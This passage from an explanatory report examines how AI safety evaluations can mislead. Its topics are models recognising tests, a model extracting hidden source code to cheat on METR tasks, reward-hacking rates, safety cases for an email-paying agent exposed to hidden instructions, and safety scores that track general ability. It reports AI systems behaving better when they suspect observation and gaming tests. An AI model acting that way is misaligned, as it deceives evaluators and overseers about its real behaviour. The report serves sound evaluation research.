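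Companies also keep their users' conversations private, which makes it hard to compare developers this way. OpenAI has argued that governments and independent researchers also need tests based on real use. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Forecasts based on WildChat might be worse for other companies' models, whose users may ask for different things.

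### How often models recognise tests

Tests based on real conversations have another advantage, which is that they give a model fewer clues that it is in a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition of a test as a test. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Material | Another copy of the model identifies it as a test | Model's written reasoning mentions an alignment test | Model's written reasoning discusses grading or oversight |
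|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The first column shows only that a model can identify a test when asked, often from the test's format. The other columns count cases where the model brought up being tested without being asked. GPT-5.2's awareness rate on reward-hacking tests could be reported as 1.2%, 76% or 100%, depending on the measure, so figures for two models are comparable only if the testers measured the same thing.

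Evaluation awareness can increase during training even when nobody trains for it. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on an experimental training run in which the share of alignment-test answers where the model recognised the test in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that the run was part of o3's training, before any safety training, and included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability. Greater awareness doesn't necessarily change the score. In one alignment test that OpenAI examined closely, the model reasoned more and more about oversight but misbehaved about as often at the end of the run as at the start.

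More recent models show higher rates, though on different measures. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used interpretability tools to look for signs of evaluation awareness in the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each test conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

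Evaluation awareness has also increased in Chinese models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratory Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that it rose in Chinese models from almost none to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

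### How awareness can bias a comparison

If two models recognise tests at different rates, the difference can look like a difference in safety. Suppose that models C and D both misbehave in 10% of situations they treat as real and 2% of those they treat as tests. C recognises 20% of the tests and D recognises 80%. C's measured rate is

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%,

and D's is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%.

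D looks more than twice as safe, but in ordinary use, if both models treat every situation as real, they would behave equally badly.

Some evidence of this comes from real models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The older model therefore cheated 1.7 times as often as the newer one without the line and 7.6 times as often with it. Fable 5.2 did better both times, but the size of the improvement depended mostly on whether the line was included. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

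Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

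The models' beliefs about what was being tested seem to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified in their reasoning that the aim was to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions and so treated the warning itself with suspicion. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, so some of the gap may come from differences between the situations.

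A test can rank models correctly even if it misestimates how often they misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on this test also tended to respect warnings more often in real use. Because the comparison covers only six models from one company, it is modest support for using such a test to rank models. It does not support treating the score as the rate of misbehaviour in real use.

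### Correcting for awareness

One correction is to compare only the test runs in which neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. In the example of C and D, this would give 10% for both. But this correction assumes that the remaining runs are typical. If a model recognises the most extreme scenarios as tests but not the mild ones, removing the runs it recognised leaves an easier test, which may also differ between models. The method also misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down. In one of OpenAI's tests, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of answers to 2.7% between the end of the o3 run and the release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model was behaving well for better reasons or had only stopped mentioning the oversight.

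Anthropic uses interpretability tools to try to catch awareness that the model doesn't write down. But cheema points out that the 43% figure measures how often awareness was connected to a choice, not whether it made the choice safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Readers therefore can't use it to adjust Mythos 5.2's other scores.

Testers could estimate the effect of test awareness by running the same scenarios with and without cues that reveal the test, as peralice did, and publishing both results. If the rates barely differ, awareness of those cues has little effect, however common it is. If the rates differ widely for one model but not for another, testers should report how the models compare both with and without the cues. This method measures only the effect of the cues that testers thought to change.

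Another approach is to make the tests more realistic. Williams and colleagues had a model imitate the software tools that a programming agent uses, and gave it the original conversation, the relevant code and examples of past tool responses. When another model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. That fell to 11.6% when the simulating model didn't have the additional material. But OpenAI warns that a test which seems real to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as a test. A newer model could therefore get a different score on an old test partly because it recognises the test more often.

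Evaluators sometimes decide that they can't correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested. Ivanov, citing Anthropic's system card in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that Apollo Research gave this awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has acknowledged its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

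### When cheating makes a number unusable

A model's behavior during a test can also spoil a measurement of its abilities. The outside evaluator METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR bases the estimate on more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

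In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
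|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting an attempt as a failure because the model cheated may understate its ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model.

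The choice also changes the model's rank. Transformer places GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos based on the 11.3-hour estimate, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how much the model cheats.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared, that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of rival models. This inference is reasonable but relies partly on evidence from the company whose model METR was evaluating. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

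METR found it reassuring that the cheating was obvious and that OpenAI had detected and disclosed other misbehaviour inside the company, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might be better behaved or just harder to catch. METR believes evaluators can't distinguish these cases with pre-release tests alone and would also need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

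## Do better practices lead to safer systems?

METR is concerned that a model that seems well behaved might just be harder to catch misbehaving, which is a reason to examine how a developer works as well as how its models score. But good practices protect people only if they change how systems behave, and good test results matter only if behaviour under test tracks harm in use. Medical researchers have tested both links in large studies, and engineers have argued for decades about whether good practices change how aircraft software behaves. There is very little direct evidence on either link for AI.

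### Hospital scores and deaths

Since 2004, nearly all American acute care hospitals have reported how often they give certain recommended treatments. The ten original measures included giving aspirin to heart attack patients on arrival and giving pneumonia patients antibiotics promptly. In *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (2006), Rachel Werner and Eric Bradlow compared these scores with death rates at 3,657 hospitals, after adjusting for differences between the hospitals' patients.

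Hospitals with better scores had lower death rates, but the differences were small. For heart attacks, hospitals at the 75th percentile had a death rate 0.6 percentage points lower after 30 days than hospitals at the 25th percentile, and 1.2 points lower after a year. The gaps were 0.1 to 0.2 points for heart failure and 0.1 to 0.5 points for pneumonia.

A second study of the same measures had a result closer to the first than its more favourable wording suggests. The Commonwealth Fund (2007) quotes the study's lead author, Ashish Jha, as saying that high performance went with 7% to 15% lower odds of death for each condition. If 15% of patients die, odds that are 7% to 15% lower correspond to a death rate of 14.1% to 13.0%, a difference of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. That could mean many lives across a whole country, but it's a weak reason to choose one hospital over another.

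Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008), in *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, then checked whether the measured treatments could account for even these gaps. They used clinical studies of each treatment to work out how many deaths it should prevent. For most of the heart attack measures, the actual difference in deaths between hospitals was about three times as large as the treatment could explain. Hospitals that give these treatments more consistently are apparently also better in ways that nobody was measuring.

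A process score can predict outcomes without causing them. If a hospital raises its score by giving more aspirin, its patients get the benefit of the aspirin, but the hospital may not acquire the other qualities that used to go with a high score. Similarly, an AI company that hires outside testers because an index rewards it may not become as careful as the companies that hired them unprompted.

### Why two checklist studies disagree

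A surgical checklist is a process that hospitals can choose to adopt, which makes its effect easier to study. Surgical teams use it to confirm basics aloud, such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after a 19-item list was introduced in eight hospitals in eight countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same kind of comparison at 101 hospitals in the province, which had told its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

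| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

The first study suggests that the checklist nearly halves deaths. In Ontario, neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval there runs from 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher, so the checklist may still reduce deaths, but the result is hard to reconcile with a halving.

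The studies may disagree for several reasons. The eight hospitals had volunteered for a study, and people tend to work better when they know someone is watching. Neither study had a control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have affected the results. The eight hospitals also started with twice the death rate, which left more room to improve. But Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall even in emergency operations, where about 4.5% of patients had died.

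The explanation that matters most for AI is that Ontario's hospitals may not really have used the checklist. The hospitals themselves reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but the province required no team training. Leape, a Harvard researcher whose editorial accompanied the study, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014). Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, though staff may also have been more likely to complete it for patients in less danger.

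A rating that credits an AI company for having a testing programme has the same weakness, because the company may get that credit for little more than completing a form.

### A drug that improved the surrogate

Medicine also provides a warning about the second link. Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if they have many extra heartbeats, so doctors hoped that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Its investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and kept the 1,727 for whom a drug suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned each of them to that drug or a placebo.

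Everyone in the comparison therefore had extra heartbeats that a drug was known to suppress. *Preliminary report* (1989) reported that after an average of ten months, 7.7% of the patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reported fuller results, with 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

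Extra heartbeats did predict death, but suppressing them with these drugs made death more likely. Observational data alone could not have revealed this. The two groups had similar rates of fainting, repeat heart attacks and other non-fatal events, so a researcher who counted only those would have thought the drugs harmless.

Training a model to cheat less on tests may not make it safer, even if models that cheat less on tests also cause less trouble in use. The training might teach the model to be honest or to cheat in ways that the test misses, and the score would improve in both cases. To tell which had happened, researchers would have to measure something closer to harm, as the heart trial did by counting deaths.

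### Process standards for aircraft software

Aviation regulators accept conformance with a standard called DO-178C as one way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. DO-178C and its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B, require developers to review the requirements, test the code, and keep records that link the two, among other things. Neither standard requires developers to measure directly how safe the software is. DO-178B sets more objectives for software whose failure would be more dangerous, with 28 for Level D, 57 for Level C, 65 for Level B and 66 for Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft.

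McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, questioned whether there was evidence that risk varies with the level of rigour in software safety standards, and discussed judging software by evidence about the product instead. Ladkin (2005) wrote that nobody had demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a model development process and the quality of the resulting product. As *Software Safety Arguments* explains, the dispute is hard to settle because investigators have trouble detecting software failures in accidents, companies guard their failure data, and the required level of safety is extremely high.

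Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, noted that over 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had ascribed the loss of an aircraft carrying passengers to software failure. Defenders of the standard can cite this record, but Daniels called it "comforting and surprising" because after 22 years there were still no public data on how many defects the standard prevented at any level. He worried that companies looking for savings might drop an activity that turned out to matter.

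The record may have other explanations. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, thought the standard probably worked, but gave some of the credit to the industry's long experience, caution and habit of investigating every accident. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, make the general objection that careful developers may both follow the standard and build safe software. At a workshop they organised, several participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe systems without it. A standard could still help by keeping out incompetent firms or giving inspectors a reason to refuse approval.

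Daniels cites an analysis by Andy German, who worked on code from a Lockheed transport plane and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B. This is direct but weak evidence against the standard. Level A adds only one objective and stricter rules on independent checking, so the comparison reveals almost nothing about the 65 objectives the two levels share. The data may also have problems. In the mailing-list discussion *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels (2019) described an analysis of the same plane's software by the company QinetiQ as flawed.

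Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed a different limit. They killed 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019 (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*). Both aircraft had a program called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Daniels (2020, *Correctness by Construction*) says there is no evidence that MCAS failed to meet its requirements. The requirements were unsafe, apparently because engineers had considered what would happen if MCAS activated once, but not repeatedly.

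DO-178B and DO-178C are mainly about whether software does what its requirements specify, so software can meet the standards and still be dangerous. AI developers' safety frameworks could fail in the same way. A company might follow every step of its framework and still release a harmful system because the framework set the danger threshold too high or left out the hazard. An auditor who checked only whether the company followed the framework would find nothing wrong.

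### The AI Safety Index beside test results

A direct check for AI is whether companies with better-rated practices have models that behave better. The table below compares the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 scores with two sets of test results described earlier, each covering one model per company. Lower rates are better.

| Company | AI Safety Index score | Reward hacking, Gray Swan, December | Attacks over a conversation, Cisco, May |
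|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 16.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 24.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 73.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| xAI | 0.65 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 88.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off) |

The Spearman correlation between the companies' order on the index and their order on good behaviour, calculated for this report, is 0.8 for reward hacking and 1 for Cisco's attacks. We would expect this if better practices led to safer systems, but it's weak evidence. Four companies can finish in 24 possible orders, and four of those give a correlation of at least 0.8, so chance would produce one about 17% of the time. Much of the agreement also comes from xAI, which is last in every column. Without it, the correlation for reward hacking is 0.5, and half of the possible orders of the three remaining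 companies would give a correlation at least that high.

The result also depends on which models and which hazard we pick. If Claude Opus 5, at 14.1%, replaces Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's model, the reward-hacking correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google, it falls to 0.6. For prompt injection, two Google models had the lowest rates in Gray Swan's December results, ahead of every tested model from the two companies that the index rates above Google.

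Five of the nine rated companies are missing from the table, including those most likely to break the pattern. Alibaba Cloud, for example, got a D- overall despite better test results than the institute expected. Practices and models also changed in the six months between the institute's last evidence and Gray Swan's results. The index itself includes four benchmark results, so some agreement with other tests is built in.

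Even a strong correlation among all nine companies would not show that better practices cause safer systems. Rich companies can afford both policy staff and more safety training, and Graydon and Holloway's point about careful developers also applies here. A company's practices also can't fully explain its results when its own models differ so much. The gap in reward hacking between Google's best and worst models is wider than the gap between OpenAI and xAI in the table.

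Following particular practices over time would give better evidence. If a developer randomly chose which releases outside testers could access before launch, the difference in behaviour between those releases and the others would show what the access achieved. Companies might reasonably refuse to do this for their most dangerous models, but they could do it for minor updates. Without random choice, they would probably send testers the riskiest releases, so outside testing would seem to make models worse.

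### From test behaviour to harm

There is even less evidence for the second link. Williams and colleagues' simulations at OpenAI partly predicted how often a model would misbehave in real conversations, but misbehaviour in a conversation isn't the same as harm. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users later experienced.

Sometimes a test doesn't cover the events that prompted it. When Artificial Analysis introduced its Safety Index, it cited recent incidents in which models pursued their goals persistently, often with harmful side effects. But the company has left malicious use of tools for a later version. A model could refuse every harmful request in the index and still delete another team's files while carrying out a harmless task. The index may be a good measure of refusal, but we shouldn't expect its scores to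 predict such incidents.

### Why incident counts can mislead

To find out whether test scores track harm, researchers need a measure of harm, and the obvious candidate is the number of incidents. Unfortunately, the number that people hear about depends on much more than safety. If *N* is how many times people use a system, *r* the rate of incidents per use, *d* the share that somebody detects and *c* the share of those that become public, then

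reported incidents = *N* × *r* × *d* × *c*.

Only *r* describes how safe the system is in use. Suppose people use Northgate's system 100 million times a year, with one incident per million uses. Northgate detects 80% of the 100 incidents and discloses 90% of those, which makes 72 reports. Southmoor's system has 10 million uses and five incidents per million. Southmoor detects 20% of its 50 incidents and discloses half of those, which makes five reports. Judged by reports, Northgate's system looks about 14 times as dangerous, although each use of Southmoor's system is five times as likely to cause an incident.

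Dividing reports by usage helps, but it would still put Northgate and Southmoor in the wrong order, with 0.72 and 0.5 reports per million uses. In the Ontario study, hospitals performed between 9 and 4,422 procedures in the three months before adopting the checklist, so comparing their raw numbers of deaths would be unfair. Hospital researchers know how many operations took place, but AI companies seldom publish comparable figures on use.

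Looking more closely for a harm can raise its count even when the harm stays the same. After Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist, recorded cases of deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, rose from 0.03% to 0.07% of procedures. More patients may have had clots, or doctors may have looked for them more often, and it's impossible to tell which from the records. An AI developer that starts monitoring its agents more closely will probably find more misbehaviour in the first few months, so its incident count may rise because its practices improved.

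Candour matters most for incidents that happen inside a company. Judging companies by a simple count of incidents would penalise OpenAI for the same disclosures that reassured METR about GPT-5.6 Sol. If buyers and regulators punish companies for every incident they report, companies will have less reason to look for incidents or admit to them. Similarly, Rushby thought that a move towards criminal prosecutions in some countries threatened the benefits of open investigation in aviation.

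Incidents with outside victims are harder to hide, but people may disagree about who is responsible for them. The Future of Life Institute says that its reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that caused mass civilian deaths. Anyone counting incidents would have to establish whether an AI system contributed, and then decide how to divide responsibility between its developer and the armed forces that used it. They would also have to weight incidents by severity, since it would be absurd to count such an event the same as a chatbot leaking an email address.

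Incident reports are still valuable because they can reveal hazards that no test included. One confirmed catastrophe can also show that a system is unsafe for a particular use, however highly its developer ranks. But incident counts are useful for comparing developers only if they all define incidents the same way, report how much people use their systems, and let outsiders check how thoroughly they look for them.

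### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Since neither practices nor test results are enough alone, some engineers combine them. Rushby describes a way to do this with numbers. He calls software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs, and uses the formula

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

Evidence about how developers built the software helps estimate the first factor, the chance that it is imperfect. Testing helps estimate the second, its failure rate if it is imperfect. Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and typically want enough random testing to show that the second is below 1 in 1,000. If they accepted that good development made the chance of imperfection less than 1 in 10, testing would only need to show a failure rate below 1 in 100. By the rule of three, that would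 take 300 tests without a failure instead of 3,000.

Rushby admits that his sketch simplifies, and it doesn't help with a chatbot, because nobody could seriously think a chatbot is perfect. But he suggests using a simple monitor that checks a complicated system and raises an alarm when it breaks a safety rule. The equivalent for an AI agent might be a short program that blocks any payment over £100 until a person approves it. Such a program might be perfect, and evidence that its developers had specified and checked it carefully would be a good reason to trust it.

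A safety case combines evidence in words rather than in a formula. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Say Northgate wants to sell an agent that reads an accounting firm's email and pays its bills. It claims that hidden instructions in an email will not cost the firm more than £1,000 in a day, and supports this with four narrower claims:

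| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Few attacks succeed | An outside team's adaptive tests |
| The agent on sale is the one the team tested | Release records, checked by an auditor |
| No more than £1,000 can leave the account in a day without approval | Code review and tests of the payment limit |
| People don't approve suspicious payments | Drills in which staff receive fake requests |

The first and fourth claims rest on test results, the second on evidence about Northgate's practices, and the third on both. A critic can see which claim is weakest and what would happen if it failed. If the attack tests proved unreliable, for instance, the payment limit would still protect the firm's money, but not its confidential letters. Northgate's separate scores for practice and behaviour did not show how one affected the other.

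A safety case can be well structured and still be wrong. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless, as Rushby notes. Developers usually write their own safety cases and have an interest in finding the evidence persuasive. They may also omit a hazard they never thought of, just as Boeing's engineers apparently never considered repeated activations of MCAS. Rushby points out that a standard draws on the experience of a whole industry, while a single safety case may have had much less scrutiny.

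These problems are likely to be worse in AI, because the industry has less experience and a model may recognise the tests that the argument relies on. Independent reviewers could look for missing hazards and try to refute each claim, but they would need access to the system and enough time.

A safety case also doesn't settle how safe a system must be. British safety law often requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the burden of further precautions would far outweigh their benefit. McDermid concluded that this principle is fundamentally difficult to apply to software, and that neither process evidence nor product evidence readily resolves the difficulty. To apply the principle to the accounting agent, Northgate would have to know how much risk another month of testing would remove.

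Safety cases don't produce a ranking either. Northgate's safety case is about an agent that pays bills, and Southmoor might write one about a chatbot for schools. A regulator could make them easier to compare by requiring every developer to argue for the same claim about the same use, and by giving the same reviewers equal time to look for flaws in each.

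## Do rising scores show that safety research is advancing?

Newer AI models often get better safety scores than older ones, but progress in safety research is only one possible reason. Newer models are also better at reasoning, recalling facts and following instructions, and those abilities can raise a safety score on their own. Test makers may have changed the test, or developers may have trained their models to do well on it.

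### How much of a safety score is general ability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety scores follow general ability. The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, used the term to mean presenting improvements in ability as improvements in safety.

They started with 26 chat models and 12 tests of ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they looked for the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differed most, which statisticians call the first principal component. Model *i*'s ability score is

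*C*ᵢ = Σ *w*ⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ,

where *B*ᵢⱼ is its rescaled result on test *j*, *w*ⱼ is the weight of that test, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. If all 12 weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score √12, or about 3.5. The actual scores ran from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, so models that did well on one test mostly did well on the others.

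Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, reversing the safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They report this capabilities correlation as a percentage, so 82.2% means ρ = 0.822. They also correlated each safety score with the amount of computation used to train the model.

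| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with ability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral judgements | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | resists the jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
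| MACHIAVELLI | does less harm in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench therefore tracked ability about as well as another ability test would. A developer could expect to raise all three scores by training a bigger model, without any new safety research. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem.

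The negative correlations mean that more capable models did worse; for example, they were more sycophantic. A developer whose new model is more capable than its last one but scores the same on sycophancy may therefore have made some progress against the trend.

With only 26 models, the correlations are imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 92% for ETHICS and about −63% to 8% for the human-written jailbreaks, so the second correlation could be zero. These intervals are too narrow, because the approximation treats the models as independent and eight of the 26 came from a single Qwen family.

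It's hard to guess which benchmarks will track ability. AdvGLUE tests robustness by adding typos, paraphrases and other tricks to an ordinary language test called GLUE. Its capabilities correlation was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for GLUE. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also publish its capabilities correlation.

Their figures are now out of date, because all 26 models had open weights and came out in 2024 or earlier. Later work has found a less consistent relationship between ability and safety. Desai and colleagues, using 53 mostly newer models, found that several kinds of safety benchmark correlated slightly more with ability than with other safety benchmarks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes improvements in agents' ability and safety as only partly correlated. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*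 (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) notes that the makers of several benchmarks have reported more able models being easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own, though Li and colleagues didn't check those reports.

### A measure that works on one model and misleads across many

Whether a safety score tracks ability can depend on the formula used to calculate it, as Ren and colleagues showed for calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

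The Brier score measures the squared gap between a model's confidence and what happened, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives answers with confidence *c*, and a share *p* of them are right. The average squared gap is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence equals accuracy. The second, the refinement term, is smallest when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Root mean square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the average of the first term alone.

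Two invented models show the difference:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Boastful | 90% | 99% | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.09 |

Modest is perfectly calibrated and Boastful is overconfident, but Boastful has a much better Brier score because it gets more answers right. If a researcher then trains Boastful to state 90% confidence without changing its answers, its Brier score improves from 0.098 to 0.09, entirely because of better calibration. The Brier score can therefore compare two calibration techniques on the same model, but it is a poor way to compare the calibration of different models.

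Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in real chat models answering questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. But on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, RMS calibration error had a 47.9% correlation with accuracy, above the 40% that Ren and colleagues treated as the limit for a low correlation.

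### Subtracting the expected gain

If a safety score tends to rise with ability, we can estimate how much of a new model's improvement is in line with the trend. Say that among earlier models, each extra point on an ability test usually came with 0.8 points on a safety test. A new model scores 10 points higher than its predecessor on ability and 11 points higher on safety. The part that the trend doesn't explain is

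11 − (0.8 × 10) = 3 points.

A developer could truthfully announce an 11-point improvement in safety, but most of that gain would be expected because the model is more capable.

The 3 unexplained points could come from a new safety technique, from training on questions that resemble the test, or from chance, so they don't directly measure safety research either. The 0.8 is also an estimate. If the true figure is between 0.6 and 1, the unexplained part is between 1 and 5 points.

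A capabilities correlation can't provide the 0.8, because it depends only on how the models rank. A benchmark could have a high rank correlation with ability even if its scores rose by only a tenth of a point for each point of ability. For instance, MACHIAVELLI scores differed little between models, so the benchmark's correlation of −49.9% doesn't mean that more able models behaved far worse.

### Does it matter why a score rose?

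Users benefit from a safer model whatever made it safer. If a chatbot used to give wrong drug doses in 6 answers out of 100 and its successor does so in 2, patients are better off even if the improvement came entirely from more computing power. A hospital choosing between the two should compare their raw error rates, without adjusting for ability.

The cause of a rising score matters more to someone deciding what research to fund. Ren and colleagues argued that if a safety problem shrinks as models become more able, researchers should probably turn to problems that won't. That makes sense if the trend continues, but it may not, and users have to live with the problem in the meantime.

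Greater ability also brings dangers that a truthfulness test doesn't measure. The more able models in the study had more knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, so the same increase in ability could improve one safety score and worsen another. A higher score on one test therefore doesn't show that the overall risk has fallen, even when the improvement really benefits users.

### Correlations and techniques

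A high capabilities correlation doesn't show that safety techniques have failed. Suppose four models, from least to most able, score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a safety test. Researchers then invent a technique that adds 20 points to each score. The technique works, but the models stay in the same order, so the correlation with ability is 100% both before and after.

Subtracting the expected gain can also give safety research too little credit. If the developers with the most able models also do the most safety training, that training produces some of the 0.8 points that usually come with each point of ability, but the adjustment would attribute those points to ability.

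A low correlation with general ability doesn't make a benchmark good either. A test that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and say a low correlation only suggests that improvements come from something other than general ability.

Tests on copies of the same model are better evidence for a technique. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reviews some encouraging research on agents, in which further training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability substantially more than greater general ability alone would predict. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant is a good rule but doubt that people will keep to it. They argue that once a measure becomes popular, people face strong pressure to improve it by any means, including using a more able model. They would prefer measures that exclude ability by design, as RMS calibration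 error mostly does.

### Which models set the baseline?

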